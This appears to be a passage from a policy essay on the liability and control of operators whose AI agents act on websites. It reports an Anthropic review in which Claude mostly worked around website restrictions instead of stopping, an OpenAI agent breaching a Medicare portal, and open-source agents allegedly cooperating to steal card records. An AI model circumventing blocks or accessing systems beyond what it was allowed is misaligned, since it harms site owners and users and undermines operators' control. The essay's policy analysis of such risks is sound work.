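Most of the rules discussed so far, such as a promise to obey robots.txt, apply to operators and work only if their agents do what the operators have promised. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives reason to doubt that agents will. In most of the cases it reviewed, Anthropic's model Claude had worked around a restriction on a real website instead of stopping. The cases came from Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so they don't show how often customers' agents do the same.

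An operator can therefore break a promise without deciding to, and a rule that only requires operators to give their agents the right instructions would miss the problem. It would be better to judge operators by what their agents do, and to expect controls that don't depend on the agent's judgement. For example, if the hotel refuses a request, the operator's network could block all further requests from that agent to the hotel until a person has reviewed the refusal. This would sometimes stop a legitimate task because of a temporary fault, but it would also work when the agent had found another way in.

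Operators should also have to tell the affected sites. The hotel can see a series of requests in its logs, but the operator has the record of what the agent was trying to do. Without a duty to report, sites may not find out for a long time. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June 2026, but the government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

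It is less clear who should pay for the damage. No US federal law fully divides responsibility among an agent's developer, the business that deploys it and its user, according to 财联社. Dimon has said that customers who let an outside agent into their bank account must take responsibility for that choice. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee on September 15 that AI laboratories should not get immunity, because holding developers responsible for their products is the best way to make those products safe.

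Bessent's argument seems stronger for mistakes that only the operator can prevent. Suppose an operator's agents make wrong bookings that cost users €300,000 a year, and checks costing €50,000 would prevent most of them. If users bear every loss, the operator has little reason to pay for the checks unless it fears for its reputation. Dimon's view fits cases where the user gave a bad instruction or ignored a clear warning.

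The Perplexity ruling could also leave a gap. If a local agent gets around a block its user didn't know about, neither the operator nor the user might be liable under the CFAA, because the operator hasn't accessed the site on the court's reasoning, and the user may not have done so intentionally. The operator could still be liable in tort, which is one reason it matters that the judges left those claims open.

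Rules for operators don't help when nobody identifiable is running the service. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. People who run such agents on their own machines won't file incident reports, and a shop can't rely on an operator to restrain them.
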